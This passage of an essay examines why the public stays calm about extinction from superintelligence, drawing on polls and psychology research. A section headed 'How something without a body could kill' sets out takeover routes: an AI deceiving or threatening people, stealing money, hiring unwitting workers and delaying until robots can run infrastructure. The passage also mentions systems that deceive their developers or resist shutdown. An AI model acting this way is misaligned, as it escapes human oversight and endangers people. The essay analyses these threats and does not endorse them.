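This problem affects the three explanations unequally. People can easily notice and report that they care more about climate change. They are much less likely to notice that a threat doesn't worry them because they can't picture it, and may write only that the idea seems far-fetched. The two answers about bodies therefore show that few people consciously argue that AI cannot hurt us without a body, but they give little evidence about whether the lack of a body, a familiar image or a precedent keeps people calm.

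What people worry about provides some indirect evidence. In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities found that everyday worry about AI was more closely associated with expecting net harm from it than with expecting extinction. It offers three possible explanations: harms such as job loss are easier to imagine, people feel more able to do something about them, or the question about net harm captures every kind of concern at once.

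A survey of 51,993 Americans by Anthropic (2026) fits the same idea. YouGov recruited the participants in November and December 2025, and they marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them. The most common fears were job loss (64 percent), dependence on AI for thinking (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent). Anthropic observes that the leading fears tended to be concrete and near-term, and that each had a precedent in an earlier technology. Participants chose criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

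This could be because people worry less about things they cannot picture, or because they put the nearest problems first. The familiar harms are also the ones already happening, so telling the two explanations apart would require a harm that is easy to picture but far off, or one that is close but hard to picture.

More people may also believe that AI can be controlled than open-ended answers suggest. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under half of Americans could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could assess its ability to act against being shut down. Not knowing that a system might resist shutdown is different from being reassured by an off switch, but it means that many more people than the 8.8 percent who mentioned control could be assuming AI is controllable without saying so.

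Some people may also know their reasons and keep them private. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked respondents how many Americans they thought considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18 percent, twice the 9 percent who said they thought so themselves. The gap could mean that some respondents hid their fears, since people may attribute to others an opinion they are embarrassed to admit. But respondents may simply have overestimated how worried other people were.

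## Why a threat without a body or a precedent is hard to picture

People may stay calm about superintelligence because it is hard to picture. Comparisons with other dangers test this better than surveys of people's stated reasons, which cannot settle it. Several other threats are also invisible, new or abstract, and people fear some of them a great deal.

### Four meanings of "intangible"

Superintelligence may be hard to picture for four reasons. It has no body that a person could see, touch or fight. As PauseAI points out, people instinctively fear heights and large animals with sharp teeth, and an AI system resembles neither. It may give no visible sign of danger, since a system that was deceiving its developers could look just like a helpful one. It has no precedent, because no machine has ever outthought humanity. Finally, the concept is abstract, because "better than people at nearly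 every intellectual task" does not describe a particular object or scene.

Other threats share some of these features.

| Threat | Physical body | Visible sign | Precedent | Concrete idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | No | Only once people fall ill | Hiroshima, Nagasaki, Chernobyl | Partly: the illness is, the physics is not |
| A pandemic, as seen in 2019 | Too small to see | Sick people, once it has begun | The influenza of 1918 | Yes |
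| Climate change | No | Heatwaves, floods, shrinking glaciers | None on this scale in recorded history | No: a change in averages over decades |
| Nuclear war | Yes | Explosions and ruins | Two cities, but never a full exchange | Yes |
| Superintelligence | No | None that people agree on | None | No |

In Rethink Priorities' 2024 British survey, people most often named climate change as the cause of extinction, followed by weapons of mass destruction and pandemics, with AI far behind.

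People remain aware of climate change even though it is a statistical concept with no body, so a threat can evidently be abstract and bodiless without being forgotten. Radiation suggests that a threat doesn't need visible signs either, since many people fear it although nobody can see, hear or smell it.

The lack of a precedent is a more plausible explanation. The other threats in the table have all produced smaller examples, such as a flood, an epidemic or a ruined city. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that societies can learn from experience to manage familiar problems such as overused fisheries or pastures, but tend to neglect very rare catastrophes. Superintelligence is an extreme case because the first catastrophe might leave no one to learn from it.

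Pandemics are a partial test of whether people discount threats that have no precedent in their experience. In October 2019, Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* quoted the journalist Bryan Walsh, who wrote that nobody had "witnessed a disease rise and threaten our very existence", so people treated such threats as unreal. The influenza of 1918 had killed tens of millions, but hardly anyone alive in 2019 could remember it. Covid-19 appeared within months. The British adults who named pandemics in 2024 had just lived through one, so their answers fit Walsh's view, but they don't show how many would have said the same five years earlier.

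Asteroids also came well ahead of AI in the British survey, though no human has ever seen one devastate the planet. Most people have heard what happened to the dinosaurs, and anyone can imagine a large rock. Knowing a precedent from museums may help people picture a threat as much as having lived through one.

The four features also differ in whether they can change. AI had no more of a body in 2026 than in 2022, so its lack of one cannot explain why unprompted awareness of the danger rose steeply over that period. But precedents and visible signs can accumulate as AI systems grow more capable and some of them cause harm.

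### The argument from availability

The usual explanation for why intangibility keeps people calm has two premises and a conclusion.

1. People judge how likely an event is by how easily examples of it come to mind.
2. Superintelligence supplies no examples, except from films.
3. So people judge a catastrophe caused by superintelligence to be unlikely.

The first premise describes the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated in a series of experiments in *Availability* (1973). In one, they played people recordings of 39 names, with either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly judged that the sex with the famous names was more numerous. Other listeners, asked to write down the names, remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Listeners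 had apparently judged which sex was more numerous by which names came to mind more easily.

In another of their experiments, most people wrongly thought that letters such as K appear more often at the start of a word than in third place, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful repeat from 2016 with about 2,900 participants.

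A related finding has been harder to replicate. In 1991 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues reported that people who had to list twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour, which is difficult, then rated themselves as less assertive than people who listed six. This suggests that the feeling of ease matters more than the number of examples. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes two failed replications, one of them in a large national sample, although a review of published and unpublished studies had found a moderate effect. So what people can recall does influence their judgements, but the feeling of ease may add little. The distinction hardly matters for superintelligence, because people have no examples to recall.

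The larger difficulty is that these experiments were about counting names and words, while superintelligence would be a unique event. Tversky and Kahneman discuss unique events only at the end of their paper, and say they are speculating. They suggest that people try to imagine a story leading from the present to the event. If no reasonable story comes to mind, the event seems impossible or very unlikely, but a single compelling story can make it seem probable. Their example is a film about an accidental nuclear war, which can make such a war seem more likely to viewers for a while. If they are right, the exception for films in the second premise could be a large one.

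The second premise also leaves out examples that count against the danger. Many people have predicted the end of the world, as PauseAI notes, and all have been wrong so far. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone can easily recall these failed prophecies, or past scares about trains and cars. People also have everyday experience of AI, most of it harmless.

Research on floods suggests how such mild experience might mislead people. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) cites a 1962 study in which people living on flood plains seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to plan for. Similarly, someone who knows AI as a chatbot that invents facts may expect its future failures to be about as serious. The man who concluded from Siri's transcription errors that the danger was not close may have reasoned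 this way.

The conclusion has the least support. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports how likely people in the United States and China thought humanity was to go extinct within about a century. The median answer was 5 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China, and about three-quarters of participants in each country put the chance at 1 percent or more. The median estimate in a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk was 6 percent. These figures cover every cause of extinction, but the median in the earlier American survey about AI alone was no lower.

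Such estimates are not firm. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching some participants to multiply the chance of an event by the size of its consequences. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent in the untrained group. Neither group treated extinction as a remote possibility.

Availability is therefore a more plausible explanation of why people did not mention AI than of why they might have thought it safe. To answer an open question about extinction, a person has to recall possible causes, and a threat without examples is easy to miss. The same person may find the threat quite likely once a pollster names it. This matches the gap in the polls between prompted concern and unprompted awareness. It may also explain why people who express concern in a poll rarely worry about it day to day, since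 little in their lives reminds them of the danger.

### Psychological distance and self-reference

Two other ideas from psychology might explain why some people remain unmoved by a threat even when they think it likely and have just been reminded of it.

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people think more abstractly about things that are psychologically distant, meaning far off in time or space, unlikely, or happening to someone else. *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats* describes their 1998 experiment, in which participants imagined doing seven activities either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined moving into a new apartment next year tended to think of it as "starting a new life", while those who imagined moving tomorrow thought of packing boxes. People who expect superintelligence to be decades away might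 therefore think of it more as a topic for debate than as an event with victims.

Recent evidence casts doubt on this theory. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026), a replication by laboratories in 27 countries and regions, tested the theory's basic predictions on 11,775 people. In the original study of distance in time, the two groups differed by 0.92 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen person from the "next year" group would give more abstract answers than one from the "tomorrow" group about 74 times in 100. The replication found a difference of 0.08, or about 52 times in 100, close to chance. Distance in space made no clear difference either. Defenders of the theory reply that the samples included many inattentive participants. Until they or others produce stronger evidence, psychological distance is a weak basis for explaining public calm about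 AI.

People remember information better when they relate it to themselves. This self-reference effect has firmer experimental support, but a less direct connection with AI. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist Timothy Rogers and colleagues showed students 40 adjectives and asked a question about each, such as whether it meant the same as another word or whether it described the student. The students later recalled about twice as many adjectives from the questions about themselves as from the questions about meaning.

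In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to press for AI regulation, argue that warnings about extinction fail partly because nobody has personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. By contrast, a parent can easily imagine losing a child. The researchers found that online searches about AI regulation increased when newspapers covered the suicide of a teenager who had been confiding in a chatbot.

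However, remembering adjectives is very different from worrying about human extinction. Extinction is also a personal threat to people, since it would kill them and everyone they love. So if self-reference matters here, it must be because people have no memory of their own to connect with the warning. The spike in searches could also have other explanations, since the story was recent, sad and widely reported.

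### Why people fear radiation

Research by the psychologist Paul Slovic seems to suggest the opposite, that intangible threats cause more fear. From the 1970s onwards, Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as whether exposure was voluntary, how well science understood the risk and whether a single accident could kill many people. Two factors accounted for most of the differences between hazards. The first, which Slovic called "dread", combined horror with a lack of control, catastrophic potential and involuntary exposure. The second, "unknown", covered hazards that were new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to cause harm.

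The number of deaths a hazard caused was a poor guide to how much people feared it. Slovic's review *Perception of Risk* (1987) reports how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, both ranked nuclear power first, ahead of cars, handguns and smoking, while experts ranked it twentieth.

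Superintelligence has almost every characteristic on both lists. By the usual account, people could not control it, most did not choose it, it might kill everyone, and even its developers do not fully understand it. People should have ranked nuclear power near the bottom if new and invisible dangers were hard to fear. Slovic's evidence suggests that the public should have been quick to fear superintelligence, partly because it is intangible.

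Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear power was less intangible than it looks, because people had images of it. Their example is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. No full nuclear war had happened, but viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of older people remembered cities burning in the Second World War. People could also picture radiation through the illness it caused. In the weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, people who had seemed unhurt lost their hair, bled from the gums and died.

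The history of radiation supports this reply. In the 1920s, before radium's victims were well known, some Americans drank it dissolved in water as a health tonic. X-rays are also invisible radiation, but most people associate them with a hospital visit. In Slovic's rankings, the League's members put X-rays 22nd, while experts put them seventh. Before the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the League's members had already ranked nuclear power first, so their images of disaster probably came from the bomb.

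People do not seem to need personal memories of a threat to fear it. Few Americans alive in 2025 could remember the war, yet more than half picked nuclear war from YouGov's list that year. Photographs, films and school lessons can evidently preserve a fear after the witnesses have died.

Images do not explain every case, though. Many people distrust genetically modified food, though it is new and invisible and has no disaster or recognisable victims to picture. The danger may seem personal because people eat it. X-rays differ from nuclear power in more than imagery, since patients usually agree to them and expect to benefit.

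Slovic gave participants a list of hazards to rate, so they did not have to think of nuclear power themselves. Their ratings therefore resemble prompted concern, which was high for AI from the first polls. The two bodies of research may be compatible. Slovic's findings may describe how people react when someone names a hazard, while the lack of examples may explain why so few people named AI themselves.

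It is also uncertain how much dread superintelligence evoked. Dread predicted people's fears better than unfamiliarity did, and it depends partly on whether people believe a hazard is beyond control. Someone who assumes that people can always switch a machine off would rate superintelligence as new but controllable, and might not dread it.

### How something without a body could kill

Some people also doubt the threat because software has no body. They argue that it is only text and numbers inside a computer, so it cannot hurt anyone who stays out of its way. Only 0.6 percent of the people who rejected the CAIS statement mentioned this reason.

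Software already controls machines that can kill. In 2018 and 2019, an automatic system on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing their noses down. Both crashed, killing 346 people. The program had no body of its own, but it was connected to a large aircraft. The deaths resulted from an error and required no intent. Hospitals, power grids, factories and water systems also depend on software, so whoever or whatever controls that software can affect the people who rely on them.

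A system could also act through people. Dictators have killed millions by giving orders that others carried out. An AI system that can write and speak can persuade, deceive or threaten people. Someone who receives plausible instructions from a supposed manager or client may follow them without knowing that they came from a machine.

An AI system that could earn or steal money could rent computers, buy equipment and hire people to do the physical work it couldn't do itself. Each task could look innocent, and none of these people would need to understand what their work was for.

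These routes show that something without a body can kill, but not that it could kill everyone. A more serious objection is that AI systems need electricity, chips and repairs, all of which depend on human workers, so a system that destroyed humanity would soon stop running. The standard reply is that a capable system would wait until machines could do this work, which is why accounts of AI takeover usually place control of robots late in the sequence. A sceptic can answer that the wait would give people time to notice and respond. The disagreement is then about whether people could still correct the system.

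Someone could accept that a superintelligence doesn't need a body to cause harm and still struggle to picture the threat. A chain of emails, payments and software updates is much harder to visualise than a missile. Answering the objection that AI has no body may therefore change what people believe without changing how they feel.

### How people react to the idea of extinction

Yudkowsky describes several other biases that could make people underreact to any extinction threat, even one that is easy to picture. One is scope neglect, the tendency for concern to grow far more slowly than the number of victims. In one study, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of oil. On average, one group offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, another $78 to save 20,000, and the third $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that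 people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and respond to that image, whatever the number of birds.

If feelings follow images in this way, the lack of an image affects how people respond to superintelligence more than the size of the death toll does. A warning about nuclear war brings to mind a burning city, and the number of deaths adds a little to the horror. A warning that AI could kill all eight billion people may bring no image to mind. People can react this way without thinking the event unlikely, so this explanation fits the survey evidence better than the argument from availability does.

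Other people's calm can also be reassuring. In a 1960s experiment, psychologists let smoke seep into a room where people were waiting. Of the people who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, but only 10 percent did when two others in the room had been told to ignore it. Yudkowsky suggests that people who hear about an existential threat likewise see nobody reacting and conclude that there is no emergency. This could delay concern for years and then let it spread quickly, though the experiment involved strangers in a room rather than a whole society.

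Yudkowsky adds, from his own observation, that people discuss the end of humanity with a calm they would never show about the death of a child, as if it belonged to myths and novels. He also warns readers not to dismiss opponents as biased before showing that those opponents have the facts wrong. That warning also applies to explanations of public calm about AI, since someone who has considered the argument and found it weak may not be biased.

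In 2008 there were no experiments specifically on the psychology of existential risk, and Yudkowsky called for some. Schubert, Caviola and Faber later ran several for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or between 80 percent and 100 percent dying.

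Someone who counts only deaths should choose the first difference, which involves four times as many. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should choose the second, because the survivors of a smaller catastrophe could rebuild. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

They randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question, then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

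| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| A catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| A catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, and the question mentions the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a future without war, crime or sadness | 77% | 67% |

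When people heard only that a catastrophe would kill 80 or 100 percent of humanity, fewer than a quarter found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers think this is because most participants were thinking about the victims. More people gave weight to the permanent loss when the victims were zebras, or when nobody died and people only became infertile, although the American result for infertility could be due to chance. A short reminder about the long-term future raised the share to half in Britain. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder.

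Schubert and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why societies spend so little on preventing extinction. It is a limited explanation of why the public has been slow to worry about AI. The participants judged how bad extinction would be, not how likely it was or how much it worried them. Most did think extinction was the worst outcome, and a catastrophe that killed 80 percent of humanity would be reason enough for alarm. The same thinking would also apply to nuclear war and asteroids, which people name more readily than AI.

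The results may help explain why the word "extinction" had less effect than the signatories of the CAIS statement hoped. To many of them, it meant the loss of humanity's entire future. A reader who took it to mean only "a very large number of deaths" would naturally compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, whose deaths are much easier to imagine.

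## Second-order risk: harm that is indirect, later or behind other problems

"Second-order risk" has no settled meaning. It can mean that the harm from superintelligence is indirect, that it is distant in time, or that it is less pressing than other problems, and someone can believe one of these without believing all three. For example, a biologist might expect an AI-designed virus within five years and consider it the most urgent problem in the world, but still call it a pandemic risk rather than an AI risk.

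### Indirect: when something else does the killing

In many accounts of how AI could cause human extinction, people die from a weapon, a disease or a war. Misusing AI to cause such deaths does not require a superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* describes how researchers showed in 2022 that an AI system designed to find medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent.

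In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks, such as an engineered pandemic, from existential risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one themselves. A war between great powers is a risk factor because it could lead countries to build and use worse weapons. Doctors make a similar distinction when they record lung cancer as a cause of death and smoking as a risk factor.

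AI can be both a risk, when a system escapes control and destroys humanity, and a risk factor, when it helps a terrorist design a virus. Suppose an engineered pandemic had a 1 percent chance of ending humanity this century without advanced AI, and a 3 percent chance with it. AI would then account for two-thirds of the danger, but someone listing possible causes of extinction might write only "a pandemic".

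Pollsters can miss AI's role for the same reason. Suppose the fifty-year-old nurse fears that a cult will use AI to design a virus that kills everyone. The table shows how different surveys would probably count that fear.

| Survey question | The nurse's answer | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Name three possible causes of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | "A man-made virus" | Unaware of AI as a cause |
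| The same question | "Terrorists using AI to make a virus" | Aware of AI as a cause |
| Pick up to three causes from a list (YouGov) | A pandemic | Pandemic only, unless the nurse also picks AI |
| What is the main reason you rate AI's risks as high? (Pew) | "Criminals will use it" | Bad use of AI |
| Which concerns you more, people using AI or AI agents? (Quinnipiac) | People using AI | Concern about misuse |

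In the observatory's survey, two people who both fear a virus made with AI can end up in opposite groups because one names the virus as the threat and the other names AI.

This probably has a small effect on the published figures. In Britain in 2024, 37 percent of adults named pandemics as a likely cause of extinction and 9 percent named AI. If one in ten of those who named pandemics had an AI-designed virus in mind, as many as 13 percent could have seen a danger from AI. But Covid-19 was recent, and most people who named pandemics were probably thinking of something similar.

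### Nielsen's argument about rogue machines

Nielsen thinks the basic danger lies in power, whoever holds it. This view starts from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that some technology may be cheap and simple enough for a small group to make, yet able to destroy civilisation. Nobody knows of such a technology, but Nielsen's candidates include an engineered virus and "mirror bacteria", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. A superintelligence could discover such a technology sooner than people, and could help those who lack the skill to build it themselves.

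Some people would want that help. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse. It had more than 10,000 recruits and, according to one historian, enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed only dozens, but with a more competent adviser it might have killed many more.

Such an adviser could be perfectly obedient. Nielsen thinks people overlook this because they are used to technology that humans ultimately control. They find a rogue machine hard to believe in, and may then dismiss the wider danger too. About 30 of the 342 Americans who rejected the CAIS statement wrote that AI would stay under human control. Those who thought this ruled out extinction overlooked that the humans in control could cause it.

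The wider public does not seem to dismiss the risk of misuse. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, more Americans were worried about people using AI harmfully (52 percent) than about autonomous agents (33 percent), and only 2 percent volunteered that AI would not harm humanity. Many people who are less worried about rogue machines are therefore still worried about AI. Nielsen was mainly trying to explain disagreements among well-informed people, and based the argument on experience rather than a survey.

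However, "harm to humanity" can mean fraud or propaganda as well as extinction. A respondent thinking of faked videos might worry a great deal about misuse without connecting it to extinction. Nielsen could still be right about why such a person leaves AI off a list of possible causes of extinction.

If AI does its damage through human failings, it may not seem to need separate attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* calls this the argument from human frailty:

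1. AI threatens humanity's existence only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice.
2. So people can reduce the danger by reducing those failings.
3. They already have good reasons to do that, whatever they think about extinction.
4. So scenarios involving superintelligence deserve few extra resources.

The last step is weak, because people may need to study those scenarios to know which failings matter most. A government that wants to prevent an AI-designed pandemic, for example, has to find out which AI systems could help design one. The first premise may also be trivial, because almost any disaster involving technology looks like human failure if someone traces the decisions back far enough, and that does not tell anyone what to do about it.

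### Later: from "not yet" to "no need to act"

About a fifth of the people who rejected the CAIS statement wrote that AI was not a threat yet. This does not by itself show that nobody needs to do anything about it. That conclusion depends on several premises that people seldom state:

1. AI is not dangerous now.
2. It will become dangerous gradually.
3. People will notice clear warning signs and agree on what they mean.
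4. They will then have enough time to prepare.
5. Starting earlier would gain them little.

The third and fourth premises depend on timing. Suppose a convincing warning will come in *W* years, preparation takes *P* years and the danger arrives in *D* years. Waiting for the warning is safe only if *W* + *P* is no greater than *D*. If dangerous systems are ten years away and governments need six years to agree on rules and enforce them, waiting works only if the warning comes within four years. If those systems are five years away, governments would finish a year too late even if they started today.

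People have good reasons to expect enough time to respond. Societies usually allow new technologies and deal with problems as they appear, and Nielsen accepts that this has worked for thousands of innovations. In 1974, chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit the gases two years later. The damage was slow enough that people could survive a 13-year delay. Societies responded less well to asbestos and leaded petrol, but those mistakes did not threaten everyone at once.

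Nielsen objects that this approach works only if institutions can keep up with the technology. Even experts can fail to foresee a sudden change. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also expects people to solve many of AI's early problems, so those who warn about extinction would keep seeming wrong. People could then grow more confident about waiting even as the danger came closer.

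### Exponential growth bias

People may also expect more time than they have because they misjudge exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling over equal periods. *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment* gives a well-known puzzle about algae that double in area every day and cover a whole pond after 60 days. Many people are surprised that the algae cover half the pond on day 59.

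Suppose someone looks at the pond on days 50 and 51 and assumes the algae will keep adding the same area each day.

| Day | Actual share of the pond covered | Share expected from steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 51 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 55 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 58 | 25% | 0.9% |
| 59 | 50% | 1% |
| 60 | 100% | 1.1% |

For several days the forecast is wrong by only a few percentage points. By the time the error is obvious, there is almost no time left to clear the pond.

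Exponential growth bias is the tendency to expect roughly linear growth when growth is exponential. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports that it occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. Knowing about the bias does not prevent it either. In an experiment described in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80 percent of participants expected others to underestimate case numbers, but they still did so themselves. Their estimates improved when the researchers described growth as a doubling time instead of a daily percentage.

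The bias can affect what people want governments to do. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three experiments with Americans in March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. Since their early guesses were too high, they had not simply assumed that the outbreak was small.

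In the second experiment, Lammers and colleagues told some participants that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. In the third, everyone learned the doubling time, but only some worked out the number of cases in three-day steps before estimating the number 15 days ahead. Their final estimates were 173 percent higher than those of participants who guessed straight away. In both experiments, participants who received help also showed more support for social distancing.

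Trippenbach and colleagues think the same bias makes forecasts of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, but they did not test this. Coronavirus cases are easy to count, while no single number measures how dangerous AI is. Progress in AI could also slow down if developers ran short of chips, electricity or ideas. The man who dismissed the danger because Siri could not transcribe his messages may have been judging the technology as though it would not change at all, rather than underestimating its growth.

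### What changed between 2023 and late 2026

The Siri user judged AI by what it could do in 2023, as did the respondents who thought it could not cause extinction because it was not sentient. Neither answer was foolish as a description of AI at the time.

By November 2026, AI was doing much more than transcribing messages. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year. This was largely because AI was speeding up the company's own development work. I. J. Good described this kind of feedback loop in 1965, although its later stages remain uncertain.

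Judging AI by its recent progress would be misleading if the pace kept doubling, though nobody knows whether it will. If progress ran at two, four and then eight times its old speed over the next three years, those years would bring as much progress as 14 years at the old speed. Someone who expected the pace to stay at twice its old speed would predict only six years' worth.

After these changes, the Siri user can no longer point to poor transcription as a sign that AI has a long way to go. The changes do not prove that AI could kill everyone or settle whether it is sentient.

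If people were calm because the danger seemed distant, concern should have grown as AI improved. In polls, unprompted awareness rose steeply after 2023, but prompted concern was almost the same in spring 2026 as three years earlier. Concern may have changed so little because YouGov's question gives no deadline, so people who expected the danger to come later could already say they were concerned in 2023.

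### Behind other problems: where AI ranks

Even people who consider extinction likely can put AI behind other problems. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and did not list AI.

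So only about 2 percent both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI that highly must have had some other reason, such as jobs.

Saying that people "don't care" overstates the result, because a voter who can name only two issues has to leave out others they care about. People may also name the problems they want politicians to deal with now, even if they consider others more serious. The nurse could fear extinction from AI and still vote on rents and hospital staffing, especially if no local candidate had a plan for AI.

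Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs offer another explanation, which is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. For most industries, voters in the poll opposed a ban on automation, but they supported one for software engineering and manufacturing, which already had the most exposure to AI. This fits the explanation, though such a ban would protect jobs rather than prevent extinction.

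AI also ranked low outside the United States. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered the use of AI a less important problem than issues such as war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet according to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60 percent of people in various polls express concern about losing control of AI.

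AI ranked much higher in a poll that asked about the future. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. The poll covered different countries and used a looser standard than a voter's top two issues, so the comparison with 6 percent is inexact. But it suggests that some people who don't list AI among today's problems expect it to become one soon.

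### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Polls from the American midterm elections show how much an issue's ranking depends on the question. In October, when a New York Times/Siena poll let voters name any issue as the most important to their vote, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). In an NBC News poll the same month, 3 percent considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). But in NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers had been a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, *The AI Factions*, 2026).

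The same voters could have produced all three results. Someone who must choose a single issue might say the cost of living. If a pollster asks whether data centers were a major factor, the same person can say yes, and could say the same of several other issues. Campaigners can therefore find a number to support almost any claim about how much voters care about AI.

Opinion on data centers was lopsided when voters could decide on them directly. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures in ten states, of which 40 went against the industry. It is less clear how far AI influenced the choice between candidates:

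- Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.
- Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win.
- Irwin and colleagues think AI probably affected issues that did decide votes, including the economy and a sense that the government served wealthy interests.

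The exit polls support some caution about AI's influence on how people vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Other considerations decided their vote, despite their opposition to one part of the AI industry.

Voters' main objection to data centers was that they could raise electricity prices, according to Reason, and more voters named the cost of living as their top concern than any other issue. AI became politically important partly by making an older problem worse. Trippenbach and colleagues had similarly argued in 2025 that many people see AI as one of several forces making life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a separate problem.

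Warnings about extinction are harder to connect with household bills. AI could therefore keep rising among voters' priorities while extinction stayed near the bottom, and a poll that treated "AI" as a single issue would not show the difference.

### Is there a limit to how much people can worry?

People might also rank extinction low because they are already worried about other things. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which psychologists first used to explain changes in concern about the environment, concern about one problem falls when other worries become more prominent. During the recession after 2008, for example, researchers found signs that economic worries had displaced concern about climate change. If the same applies to AI, years of inflation, war and disease could have kept concern about it low.

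The pandemic provided a stronger test. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. They rated climate change about as serious as before on three of four measures, and very slightly less serious on the fourth. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose Covid-19.

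Attention changed much more. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British posts on Twitter. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. Yet the survey showed little sign that people considered climate change less important.

Public opinion on AI shows a similar gap. Many people express concern about extinction when asked, but few raise it themselves. Limited attention could explain this even if concern is not limited. But AI may differ from climate change, which Evensen and colleagues suggest may have become a permanent worry for many people in Britain. Extinction from AI was a new idea to much of the public in 2023, so other worries might have displaced it more easily.

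*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, in which worry about one threat makes people more anxious about others. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence for a finite pool mixed, noting that some researchers have found less worry about climate change during armed conflicts.

### Do extinction stories displace present harms?

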